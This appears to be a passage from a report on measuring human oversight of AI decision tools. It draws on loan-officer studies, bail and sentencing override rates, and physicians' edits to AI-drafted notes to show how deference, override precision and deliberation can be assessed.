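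The officers' decisions differed greatly from the AI's recommendations. On average, they approved a limit of 161,846 yuan where the AI had recommended 126,947, charged 14.5% interest instead of 18.2%, and allowed 25 months instead of 17. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans.

Chinese privacy law does not let the company keep rejected applications, so the study has no data on them. The company told the researchers that officers rarely refuse an applicant whom the AI has approved. If so, the missing data matters little. A bigger difficulty is estimating what each loan would have earned on the AI's terms, because that depends on how much the borrower would have drawn. In one example from the paper, the AI recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%. The officer approved 200,000 at 13.8%, and the borrower drew 100,000. The researchers assume that borrowing rises in proportion to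 the limit, so this borrower would have drawn 50,000 under the AI's limit. The actual loan made a profit of 5,933 yuan, compared with an estimated 3,491 on the AI's terms. The officer's value added is the difference between the two profits, which is 2.44% of the amount lent.

But the AI's limit would also have covered 100,000 yuan. If the borrower had needed exactly that much and borrowed it at the AI's higher rate, the loan would have earned about 6,982 yuan, and the officer's value added would be −1.05%. The researchers' main assumption has some basis, since customers with higher limits did borrow more, but it means an officer can add value simply by lending more. When the researchers tried the alternative assumption, most of the patterns they had found became weaker.

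On average, the officers added 0.2% of the amount lent. In their slides, Chen and colleagues report a median of 0.18% and a positive figure for 57% of loans. For loans the AI recommended refusing, the calculation assumes that the company would otherwise have lent the money to other customers at the previous month's average rate. This assumption is reasonable, but the researchers also tried using the AI's own recommended rate for every loan. That raises the average interest rate in the AI-only scenario from 16.4% to 18.2%, which lowers the officers' estimated contribution. Because that contribution averages only 0.2%, the choice of rate could determine whether it is positive or negative.

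The level of human value added is therefore hard to trust, but a change in it is more informative, as long as the lender keeps the formula fixed. If a lender switched from one assumed rate to the other halfway through a five-year series, the measure would jump even if the officers' judgment had not changed.

The study also provides little evidence about whether officers can tell who will repay. The company collects debts so effectively, sometimes by contacting a borrower's relatives and business associates, that too few borrowers defaulted on their principal for the researchers to analyze.

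### What made the officers more or less useful

The spread around the average was wide, with a standard deviation of 6.2 percentage points. Chen and colleagues looked for circumstances in which officers did better or worse. For each circumstance, the table gives the difference in human value added between loans with and without it, in percentage points of the amount lent.

| Circumstance | All of 2024 | January–June | July–December |
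|---|---|---|---|
| Officer's comments mention family support | +0.46 | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Comments explain a lawsuit or odd cash flow | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| Comments discuss the business's prospects | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.47 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | −1.00 | −1.57 | −0.31 |
| Officer is behind colleagues in approvals | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Officer approves the loan in the busiest hours | −0.23 | 0.00 | −0.60 |
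| Officer approves the loan around a public holiday | −0.39 | −0.22 | −0.85 |

The first three rows concern soft information, meaning facts that are hard to enter on a form or verify. One officer, for example, wrote that a borrower's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. Officers who recorded such facts added more value. They added less when they shared a home province with the borrower, probably because they were more lenient. Random assignment makes that finding more believable, since officers could not pick applicants from home. The last two rows are meant to capture fatigue, though nobody measured it directly.

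Each of these circumstances, even together with the month, the industry and the identity of the officer, explains only 1% to 2% of the variation between loans.

The last two columns differ because the company changed how it evaluated officers on 1 July 2024. Until then it had no formal evaluation policy, and officers had reason to focus on how many loans they approved. The new policy gave equal weight to that number and to the default rate on loans from the previous 12 months. Afterwards, personal ties did much less damage and some kinds of soft information were worth more, but busy hours and falling behind colleagues did more harm. The policy may not explain all of these changes, because the company separated its lending and sales departments at about the same time and there was no comparison group. Still, human value added can clearly shift within six months for reasons unrelated to skill,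 so anyone tracking it should record when pay, targets and reporting lines change.

The study also can't show whether anyone's judgment got worse, because the company hired experienced officers from other institutions, not the people who had worked there before. People made the decisions from 2016 to 2020, and the AI made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then hired the officers because regulators had capped interest rates, so it could no longer charge risky customers more, and because it wanted to reach businesses about which the AI had less information. The study does show that a firm can regain human judgment by hiring after two and a half years without it, at least while other firms still employ people who have it.

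### When discretion helps

The strongest evidence against relying on loan officers comes from car loans. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020) reports an experiment with 140,000 randomly assigned applications. Loans underwritten by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit than those underwritten by people and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The paper's published abstract adds that people did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complex ones. This counts against the common idea that the machine should handle the routine cases and people the difficult ones.

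Earlier work by Liu on more than 30,000 small-business loans in China suggests why. Chen and colleagues report that Liu found loan officers used less of the recorded information than a machine-learning model did and gave too much weight to whatever stood out. Complex applications contain more information that officers can overlook.

Jansen and colleagues compared human underwriting with full automation. They did not test people who could see the algorithm's recommendation, so the experiment does not measure what human judgment adds to it.

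Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, ran an experiment with 428 companies that sell to other businesses on credit. The same scoring platform recommended credit limits to all of them. From 30 November 2018, a random half also had a slider that let them raise or lower each limit to reflect what they knew about a customer. These companies departed further from the recommendations, and their customers' later payment behaviour and credit scores improved more than those of the other companies' customers.

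The improvement in credit risk came entirely from very obscure private firms, which had neither public accounts nor social media. For other customers, the extra discretion made no detectable difference. Where several suppliers competed for a customer, discretion led to worse credit risk but higher sales, and the suppliers may have considered the sales worth the added risk. The data end in February 2019, three months after the slider appeared, and one of the researchers was on the platform's advisory board.

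In *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang and colleagues, 2025), human evaluators reviewed loan applications with an algorithm. The researchers varied how much the evaluators knew about the applicant and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons. The evaluators and the algorithm made better decisions together than either made alone. Tian Lu, one of the researchers, says in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the algorithm was already very accurate and that the gains came from a small number of corrections. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. Evaluators did best when they overrode the algorithm because its reasons contradicted one another. Seeing the reasons hardly increased how often they disagreed, but it improved their overrides.

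The experiment changed what evaluators saw and did not tell them to be more sceptical. The article's statement that officers decided better when "encouraged to critically evaluate" the recommendations could therefore mislead a manager. A general instruction to question the recommendations might only produce more bad overrides.

*1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025), a related experiment at an Asian microloan company, found that people reduced defaults compared with the machine alone when they had both extensive information and the machine's explanations. People who had only one of the two did no better than the machine.

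Together, these results suggest that people add value when they know something the model doesn't and can tell when it matters. The second condition is hard to meet. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes three experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people gave the algorithm about the same weight whether or not they had useful information of their own. It helped to tell them which facts the algorithm had considered. A lender should therefore calculate human value added separately for applicants about whom the AI knows little. If it averages them with everyone else, the result could easily hide a loss of judgment in those cases.

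### When lenders stop asking

The clearest case of a slow decline in lending did not involve AI. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) studied US subprime mortgages (home loans to people with weak credit records) issued between 1997 and 2006. Over this period lenders increasingly sold their loans to investors, a practice called securitisation. The investors could see a borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, but not whether the lender had learned that the borrower might soon lose his job or that the appraiser had overvalued the house.

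This left lenders with much less reason to find out. Suppose an interview costs a lender $200 and avoids an average loss of $500 by screening out bad borrowers. A lender that keeps all its loans should do the interview. If it sells 80% of them, and investors pay the same price whether or not it did the interview, it spends $200 to avoid only $100 of its own losses. In the researchers' model, investors realise this and lower their prices, but the lender still has no reason to collect the information.

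Two changes in the data fit this account. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained only 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 but almost 50% by 2006, so anything else the lender knew could explain much less of it. Rates for people with the same credit score also became more alike, especially at low scores, where other knowledge about the borrower matters most.

The researchers then fitted a statistical model of default to loans from 1997–2000, when lenders sold relatively few of them, and applied it to later loans. It predicted too few defaults because borrowers with the same recorded characteristics had become riskier, and its errors grew as securitisation spread. The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and large loans relative to the value of the house, and smaller when the borrower had fully documented income and assets.

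Because a model can fail for many reasons, the researchers first tested it on a period when it should have worked. A model fitted to the earliest low-documentation loans predicted defaults on those from 1999 and 2000 with an average error of about zero. They also considered whether falling house prices explained the later errors, but the model had already predicted too few defaults for loans made between 2001 and 2004, while prices were rising. When they allowed for house prices and kept refitting the model to recent loans, about half of the error remained.

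Rajan and colleagues infer from interest rates and defaults that lenders stopped collecting soft information, but nobody observed the loan officers. Borrowers may also have lied more often on their forms, or lenders may have knowingly accepted worse applicants because investors would bear the loss. Either change would have raised defaults most among borrowers with little documentation. The study is good evidence that something unrecorded had been protecting lenders and then stopped, but weaker evidence of what it was.

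AI could have a similar effect through a different incentive. If a score doesn't use what a caseworker learns by telephone, calling takes time and seldom changes the outcome, as with the benefits officer who stops calling employers. The model's predictions also get worse when staff stop screening people, because developers usually train it on people whom staff had already screened. Without that screening, people with the same score are riskier on average. An analyst might then conclude that the AI had got worse and the staff were fine, although the change in the staff's behaviour caused the decline.

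### A test for information that staff no longer collect

An institution can adapt this method to its own records. For a lender the steps are as follows.

1. Choose an early period when staff still gathered their own information, ideally before the AI arrived. Use only facts that the forms recorded in the same way then and now, and give every loan the same time to fail, such as 24 months.
2. For each year, calculate how much of the variation in officers' interest rates or limits those recorded facts explain.
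3. Fit a model that predicts default from the same facts, using approved loans from the first part of the early period.
4. Try it on loans from the rest of the early period. If its average error isn't close to zero, the model isn't good enough for the test.
5. Apply the model unchanged to each later year, and subtract the predicted default rate from the actual one.
6. Do this separately for applicants with little documentation and for those with a lot.
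7. Repeat the comparison with local unemployment or house prices in the model, and again with a model refitted to recent years.

Suppose the model predicts that 8% of thinly documented borrowers will default, and 11% do. For well-documented borrowers, it predicts 4%, and 4.5% do. The error is 2.5 percentage points larger for thinly documented borrowers, where unrecorded information should matter most, as one would expect if loan officers had stopped asking questions. A recession can produce a similar pattern if it hits thinly documented borrowers harder, which is why the last step is needed.

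In the second step, greater predictability is a warning only if the prediction errors grow as well. Decisions also become more predictable when officers stop favouring people from their home province, which is an improvement.

A lender can then look for direct evidence, which Rajan and colleagues didn't have. Telephone logs and interview times may show when the questions stopped. Officers' comments are useful too. Chen's team had three assistants sort 2,000 comments by topic, then trained a language model on the sorted comments to classify the rest. A lender could do the same and count, year by year, how often officers mention a fact that the AI doesn't have.

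To test whether the missing information matters, the lender can bring back full interviews for a random half of its thinly documented applicants. Detecting a difference between default rates of 8% and 11% takes about 1,500 loans in each half, at the same error risks as in the earlier sample-size calculations. A large lender may need a year to make that many loans, and a small one may be unable to.

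The test uses only loans that the lender made, so it can't show whether officers also stop looking for reasons to approve people whom the AI wrongly recommends refusing. If they did, defaults would not rise and might fall, but the lender would lose good customers. This could have been the more expensive kind of decline at the Chinese company, where most approved loans had gone against the AI's advice. Approving some applicants at random is the best way to detect it. Counting how often officers overturn the AI's refusals is cheaper, but the count also changes when the AI or the applicants change.

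Outside credit, the method needs some other outcome that becomes known later. A benefits office could use overpayments, provided it audits a random sample of awards. If it audits only awards that look suspicious, it will miss any overpayments among the rest.

### Nobody has followed the same officers

No study appears to have followed the same loan officers for years after they started working with AI. Chen and colleagues cover one year, and Costello and colleagues cover three months of the slider. The car-loan experiment compares people with a machine rather than with their own earlier decisions. Rajan and colleagues cover ten years, but they observed loans rather than officers, and AI wasn't the cause. The credit evidence shows that researchers can estimate what human judgment adds and that lenders can lose information without noticing. It doesn't show that AI has made any loan officer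 worse.

The Chinese company could start to fill this gap with records it already keeps. Its officers approved an average of 792 loans each in 2024, and random assignment gives them similar applicants. With a standard deviation of 6.2 points per loan, and if the loans are close to independent, the company would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 0.9 points in one officer's average value added from one year to the next, or about 0.2 points in the average for all 24 officers. Sharing a home province with the borrower lowered value added by about 1 point, so a decline of that size across all loans would probably show up even in one officer's record.

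## Reading override rates over time: evidence from courts

Measuring human value added requires outcomes that may take years to arrive. An office can calculate the override rate every month, because this takes only a log of recommendations and decisions. American courts have some of the longest records of overrides, and these records don't support treating a falling rate as proof that staff have stopped thinking or a rising one as proof that they still do.

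### What a change in the rate can mean

For yes-or-no decisions, the override rate depends on how often the AI is wrong as well as on what reviewers do:

override rate = AI error rate × error-catch rate + (1 − AI error rate) × false-override rate

Suppose the rate in an office drops from 7.8% to about 5%. The table shows three ways this could happen.

| | AI error rate | Error-catch rate | False-override rate | Override rate | Correct final decisions |
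|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10% | 60% | 2% | 7.8% | 94.2% |
| Better AI | 5% | 60% | 2% | 4.9% | 96.1% |
| Easier cases | 5.2% | 60% | 2% | 5.0% | 96.0% |
| Deference | 10% | 35% | 1.6% | 4.9% | 92.1% |

In the "easier cases" row, the AI is the same as before. It still errs on 18% of hard cases and 2% of easy ones, but hard cases have shrunk from half of the caseload to a fifth. Only deference makes the decisions worse, and you can't distinguish it from the other two by the override rate alone. A steady rate is no more reassuring, as the earlier example with a constant 4% showed.

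A rising override rate is ambiguous too. Staff may have learned where the AI is weak and be using their own judgment. Or they may be drifting back to old habits, or have lost trust in the AI after one notorious mistake and now reject good advice along with bad. The AI may also have got worse, or the cases may have become harder.

Some departures have nothing to do with what the AI recommended. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), based on interviews with 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania, found that judges overwhelmingly ignored a new sentencing tool, which they called "useless" and "boring". The study attributes this less to distrust than to organisational causes, including each county's customs for pre-sentence reports and the changes that the state's sentencing commission had made to the tool after years of resistance. A judge who never looks at the score will still agree with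 it in many cases, and a log would count the rest as overrides. An office should therefore also record whether staff opened the recommendation.

### Two states where judges drifted away from the tool

Judges in Kentucky and Virginia seem to have overridden a system more as they got used to it. If automation bias grows with use, we would expect them to override it less.

Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the person can go home until the trial. The judge may require money bail, a deposit the person must pay to get out of jail. Kentucky had long had a risk score for these decisions, but judges did not use it consistently. A law that took effect in June 2011 required judges to use the score and made release without money bail the default for everyone with a low or moderate score. Judges could still override that default.

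In 2018, the economist Megan Stevenson examined the reform using data on more than a million cases. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose from 63% to 67%. If judges had always followed the default, the share would have risen by 37 points. Within a couple of years, the actual share was lower than before the law.

The median judge granted release without money bail to 37% of these defendants, and so overrode the default about two-thirds of the time. Some judges granted it to more than 70% and others to almost nobody.

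The Kentucky series tracks releases, which are only an indirect measure of overrides. A defendant who pays bail counts as released even though the judge overrode the default, so 67% of defendants could be released while the median judge followed the default in 37% of cases. Releases could also fall because judges set higher bail or defendants had less money.

Virginia introduced a sentencing tool statewide in 2002 for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences whom the sentencing guidelines would send to jail or prison. The tool was meant to identify the quarter with the lowest risk and recommend a lighter punishment for them, such as probation. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges followed fewer than half of these recommendations. The share of eligible offenders who received a lighter punishment hardly changed, from 34%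 to 33%.

The judges did use the tool, though. Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders just below the cut-off score, who got the recommendation, with offenders just above it, who did not. The two groups were otherwise almost alike, but those with the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

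Any office whose AI has a cut-off can repeat this comparison every year. A growing gap between cases on either side of the cut-off suggests that staff are deferring more. Because the comparison is between similar cases, changes in case mix distort the gap less than the override rate. However, it covers only cases close to the cut-off.

The drift has several plausible explanations. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, notes that Kentucky judges used the tool less as officials' initial support for it waned. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac think judges did not find the scores useful. Both tools were probably not very accurate, judging from similar ones. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites an analysis of six pretrial tools that scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.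 Judges in both states therefore had many chances to see the tools fail, which works against complacency.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that there is no evidence so far of judges relying too much on these tools, and that the Virginia result should calm fears of automation bias. They also call for more long-term studies. Their conclusion is reasonable for the tools they reviewed, most of which are simple statistical scores. It is much less certain to hold for a highly accurate AI, or for one that drafts a judge's reasons.

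The two series also don't show that the judges' own judgment stayed good, because nobody tested how well they decided without the score, at the start or later. A judge who ignores the score may simply be relying on something else. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research in which bail judges said they weighed many factors but seemed to follow the prosecutor's recommendation almost exclusively. In an experiment on bail decisions, a rule using only two factors best described the decisions of three-quarters of participants. A judge could therefore override most of the AI's recommendations without deliberating about any of them.

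The Virginia departures were a mixture of good and bad. Judges were lenient towards young offenders, whose scores were high because youth predicts reoffending. If judges had always followed the recommendations, the probability of incarceration for offenders under 23 would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, but it rose by only 4. Courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy, so an auditor who looked only at reoffending would count a deliberate choice as a mistake. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), the journal version of the study, also interprets this leniency as a sign that judges had other objectives. But judges were also more lenient towards white offenders with high scores than towards Black offenders with the same scores, and it's hard to think of a legitimate objective that would explain that.

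### Whether a recommendation changes who gets the blame

People may also follow a recommendation because it protects them. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, reporters will ask why, and the judge can answer that the official tool recommended release.

Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, uses the Kentucky law to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. Judges had received the risk scores before June 2011, and the scores stayed the same afterwards, but low and moderate scores, unlike high ones, now came with a recommendation not to set money bail. If judges cared only about the prediction, the recommendation should have made no difference. Albright compares the change in bail decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk ones, and separately looks at defendants close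 to the cut-off.

In the 2024 version of the paper, the recommendation raised the share of defendants who didn't have to post money bail by 10 to 15 percentage points, an increase of about half. Albright's current abstract reports an increase of 30–40% for defendants near the cut-off. These results are consistent with the rise of only 4 points in Kentucky's release rate, because some of the defendants whom judges excused from money bail would otherwise have paid it and been released.

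Albright's explanation is that the legislature takes part of the blame for a bad release because it designed the recommendation. The data fit this explanation but don't prove it, since nobody measured blame. Judges may have complied simply because the default was now law. The comparison may also be flawed. If judges didn't consistently look at the scores before 2011, as Stevenson and Doleac say, some of the change may have come from judges starting to pay attention to them. Albright tested how much such problems could affect the result, and the effect remained substantial under conservative assumptions.

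Other evidence suggests that judges consider how a decision will look. Virginia's second tool, for sex offenders, could only recommend longer sentences, yet sentences for this group fell on average after the state introduced it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover for leniency, and judges told them in interviews that a bad release has worse consequences for a judge than an unnecessary detention. Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts and found that they cited risk scores selectively, to justify harsh decisions that eased pressure from caseloads, the law or the public.

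Elections also seem to affect override rates. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive partisan election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and the rate of misconduct by defendants awaiting trial hardly changed. Anyone measuring overrides only in the months before the election would have seen deference rise suddenly, although the judges had presumably not lost any skill.

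An office can look for signs of fear of blame, as opposed to complacency, by separately counting overrides that are harsher than the AI's recommendation and those that are more lenient. Complacency should reduce both kinds, while fear of blame should mainly reduce the overrides that are hardest to defend if they go wrong, such as releasing someone the AI flagged as dangerous or paying a claim it flagged as fraudulent. The office should also mark elections, scandals and critical press reports on its chart of the override rate.

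### Whether the overrides were right

In a yes-or-no decision, every override either corrects an error or creates one, so overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them are right. Random overrides would be right as often as the AI is wrong. If the AI errs in 20% of cases, an override precision (the share of overrides that are right) of 20% is no better than chance. A precision of 35% shows some ability to spot errors, but the overrides still create more errors than they correct.

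The threshold changes if one kind of error is worse than the other. Suppose needlessly jailing someone is twice as bad as releasing someone who reoffends. Overrides that release people are worthwhile if more than a third of them are right, while overrides that jail people are worthwhile only if more than two-thirds are right.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, examines bail decisions in a US city. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, a problem known as selective labels, and the study addresses it partly by using the random assignment of cases to judges. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

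According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the study covers only 62 judges, so the successful group has about six members, some of whom could have been lucky. But the two groups seemed to use information differently. The successful judges were less likely to release defendants who faced aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The unsuccessful ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although this does little to predict whether someone will misbehave before trial. Angelova and colleagues suggest that the unsuccessful judges also overreacted more to highly salient events. An override rate for the whole court would have hidden the difference between these groups.

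In the Dane County trial, the commissioners who decide on bail saw the output of a tool called the Public Safety Assessment in a random half of hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The tool uses a person's age, charges and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and a second formula turns the scores into a recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses interim data on 1,891 cases.

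The decisions went against the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases. Showing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points (95% interval about 2 to 10), so most of the decisions that matched it would have matched anyway. Without a comparison group, a manager could easily have mistaken 70% agreement for heavy reliance on the tool. An office that ran its AI in shadow mode before launch can make a similar comparison by checking how often staff agreed with recommendations they couldn't see.

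The trial also shows how randomisation can get round the selective labels problem. Suppose 600 of 1,000 people in the group without the tool went home without cash bail and stayed out of trouble, compared with 620 of 1,000 in the group with it. Because the groups were chosen at random, both should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. The tool must therefore have prevented about 20 needless demands for cash bail. We can estimate this difference even though the total number of needless demands remains unknown.

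Ben-Michael and colleagues found that giving commissioners the tool made no significant difference to either kind of error, and that the commissioners' overrides were not reliably correct. Yet the tool alone would have done worse, because it would have needlessly demanded cash bail from more people. The evidence favours the human decisions if a needless demand for cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. Below that ratio, it doesn't clearly favour either.

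The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), reached a similar conclusion. Decisions moved modestly towards the tool's recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% avoided cash bail when the commissioner saw the tool, compared with 58% when the commissioner did not. But 28% of all defendants were involved in new criminal activity when the commissioner saw the tool and 27% when the commissioner did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers' best guess is that the tool predicted risk poorly in Dane County and that bail rarely deterred anyone. They estimate that only about 5% of people would behave differently depending on the bail decision.

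That estimate also makes it harder to say what counts as a correct override. Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as correct if the person would have committed a crime after release without it. If bail wouldn't have stopped the crime, the decision was correct only as a prediction. Before scoring overrides, an organisation should decide whether "correct" means predicting the outcome accurately or improving it.

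The algorithm beat most judges in one place and would have done worse than the commissioners in the other. The tools, the people and the methods all differed, so an organisation can't use either result to decide whether its own staff should override more or less, and has to check its own overrides instead.

### Using the rate without being misled

An override rate is most useful when it is broken down, for example by case difficulty, measured independently of the AI. One such measure is how often two people disagreed about similar cases before the institution adopted the AI. If the overall rate falls but the rates for easy and hard cases each stay the same, the case mix has probably changed.

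Override rates can also be split by the AI's confidence, because attentive reviewers should override low-confidence recommendations more often. Suppose staff used to override 20% of low-confidence recommendations and 2% of high-confidence ones, and now override 8% and 2%. If low-confidence recommendations are still wrong as often as before, staff have probably stopped checking the ones that most need it. The right pattern depends on the tool, though. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that the recommendation was worth showing only for people with fairly high scores and a warning of violence, and that even this would have reduced the error rate by only about 1 percentage point.

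The office should also calculate the rate for each decision-maker. Garrett and Monahan found in *Judging Risk* that judges varied greatly in how they used risk assessments and were divided about their value. With differences as large as Kentucky's, turnover alone can shift the average. If one of ten judges with equal caseloads retires after following 70% of recommendations, and the successor follows 10%, the court's average falls by 6 points even though no judge has changed how they decide. As with test scores, it helps to report long-serving staff separately. An individual's rate is a reason to look at that person's cases, but it doesn't show whether their judgment is good.

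Every report of the override rate should include override precision, the share of overrides that were right. An office with 10,000 cases a year and an override rate of 5% has 500 overrides. If colleagues re-decide a random 200 of them blind and find that half the overrides were right, the 95% interval runs from about 43% to 57%. Mixing in cases where the reviewer accepted the AI's recommendation keeps the colleagues from guessing that every file is an override. The office still needs seeded errors to find out what reviewers miss.

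No organisation should set a target for the override rate. Suppose staff override 300 of 10,000 recommendations, and 2% of the recommendations they accept are wrong. A manager who thinks this shows too little independence demands 500 overrides. If staff choose the extra 200 mostly arbitrarily, they will correct 4 errors and create 196, which lowers accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. If the manager sets a maximum instead, staff will give up the overrides that take the most effort to justify, including some of the best ones. Requiring extra paperwork only for overrides can have the same effect.

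There is a case for pressing people to comply with recommendations that carry out a policy. Stevenson and Doleac argue that risk scores are unlikely to reduce incarceration unless judges face a meaningful penalty for departing from them. A legislature may reasonably accept less judicial discretion in order to jail fewer people. Under such a penalty, a low override rate mostly shows that the penalty works, so the court will need blind re-decisions to find out whether its judges can still recognise a bad recommendation.

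## Measuring deliberation and written reasons

A judge who follows a recommendation may have weighed it carefully or hardly read it, and the override rate is the same either way. The difference is deliberation, which means weighing the alternatives and objections before deciding. One person can deliberate alone, as when a benefits officer asks whether a payment into an applicant's account was a gift or a loan and looks for evidence of each before deciding. A committee deliberates when its members raise objections that could still change the result.

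Correct outcomes don't show that anyone deliberated, because an officer who signs everything unread is right whenever the AI is. A careful officer can still be wrong, for example if the applicant hid a bank account. Deliberation also matters for reasons besides accuracy, since people who receive an unfavorable decision are often entitled to have someone consider their objections.

### Time spent and evidence opened

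Time per case is the easiest measure to collect, because most case systems already log it. It puts an upper limit on effort, since nobody can weigh forty pages of evidence in thirty seconds. To adjust for difficulty, an office can use cases from before it adopted AI to build a formula that predicts working time from the type of case, the page count and the number of disputed points. It then divides the actual time for each later case by the predicted time.

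The office also has to decide which pauses count as working time. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026) timed how long emergency clinicians spent editing their notes, excluding any pause of more than 60 seconds without keyboard or mouse activity. That cut-off makes sense for a study of paperwork, but it would also exclude longer pauses to think. A cut-off of about five minutes is safer for measuring deliberation.

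Paravisini and Schoar (2015), in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, timed group decisions when the Colombian bank BancaMia tried out credit scores in eight branches. A committee decided each loan application. Its members were the loan officer who had visited the applicant, the branch manager and one or two credit specialists. For four months from late 2010, the researchers chose at random which applications came with a score, and a research assistant in the room timed each discussion. The score was a simple statistical prediction of default, based on information the committee already had.

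Committees given a ready-made score spent 0.76 minutes longer on each application, an increase of 16.2% on an average of 4.7 minutes, and the extra time went mainly to difficult applications. Committees without a score failed to reach a decision in 11% of cases, and either referred the application to a regional manager or sent the officer back for more information. The score reduced this share by more than 40%. Loan sizes and default rates in the randomised comparison did not change detectably, so a bank that tracked only results could have missed the change in effort.

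For some applications, the committee had to make a provisional decision just before it saw the score. About 75% of the increase in decisions had already happened by then, so the committees were responding mostly to the prospect of a score rather than to any new information in it. Paravisini and Schoar could not establish why, but suggest that members may have cared about looking like good evaluators.

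This is good evidence that decision support does not always make people think less. But nobody recorded what the members said in the extra 46 seconds, and the trial was too short to show a slow decline. By the third month, committees reached decisions equally often with and without a score, apparently because they had learned to work out the score themselves. A chatbot that writes the arguments for both sides might also affect a discussion quite differently from a score, which leaves the arguing to the committee.

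When an AI drafts the text, the time spent on a decision is harder to interpret because people type less. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors took an average of 52.0 seconds to write an answer to a patient's question and 27.9 seconds to edit one that an AI had drafted. These totals don't show how much of the saved time was typing and how much was thinking. An office should therefore log reading time separately from writing time, and compare hard cases with easy ones. If officers used to read for 5 minutes on easy cases and 25 on hard ones, and now read for 4 and 6, they have probably stopped giving hard cases the attention they need, unless the AI has started to summarise the evidence very well.

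The same logs record which documents someone opened. Experienced staff can list the documents needed to decide a given type of case sensibly, and the office can calculate what share of them the decision-maker opened before accepting the AI's draft. An officer who never opened the payslips almost certainly didn't check them, but opening them is much weaker evidence that the officer did. Before their coding experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, some of whom described prompting the AI and approving its actions while caring only whether the final result worked. The researchers found no single behaviour that reliably indicated good or poor oversight. Once staff learn that their manager counts opened documents, they can also click through them all without reading them.

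### Changes to the AI's draft

If the office saves every AI draft, it can compare each one with the signed version and calculate the share of words changed. A falling share may mean that people have stopped reading critically, or that the drafts have improved.

Clinics already collect this figure for AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, the median note had 9.0% of its words changed, and doctors left 14.9% of notes exactly as the AI wrote them. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, so staff turnover can distort this figure too. The figure was available for only 960 of the 7,545 notes.

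*AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) provides the best evidence on change over time. The researchers followed 1,868 physicians at a US health network. The physicians accepted 80% to 90% of the AI's text unmodified, and accepted more as they gained experience over the first year. The researchers suggest that the physicians learned to structure consultations so that the AI produced better notes, but also describe the pattern as "deepening reliance". Their data fit both descriptions. The vendor's speech recognition has also improved since 2024, which would leave less to correct.

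Fewer edits do not necessarily mean more accurate drafts. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that in a small pilot at NYU Langone Health in New York, junior doctors edited a smaller share of AI-generated hospital summaries than of physician-written ones, even though senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the AI-generated summaries.

The kind of edit a reviewer makes is more informative than the number of words changed. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) separates changes in clinical content from changes in wording and formatting. Replacing "antibiotics" with the names of the drugs makes a note more specific, and changing "had a fever" to "may have had a fever" makes it less certain. Someone who makes such changes has probably compared the draft with what they know. It also matters where the edits are. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient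 AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that doctors edited the assessment and plan section most heavily. An office could similarly count substantive edits to the reasoning separately from edits to the summary of facts. But a careful reader will change nothing in a draft that is already right, so the office also needs some drafts with deliberate errors.

### Why better reasons can come with less thought

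Before AI, written reasons were fairly good evidence of deliberation because somebody had to think of them. For example, because loan officers wrote their own comments, the comments could show what soft information they had gathered.

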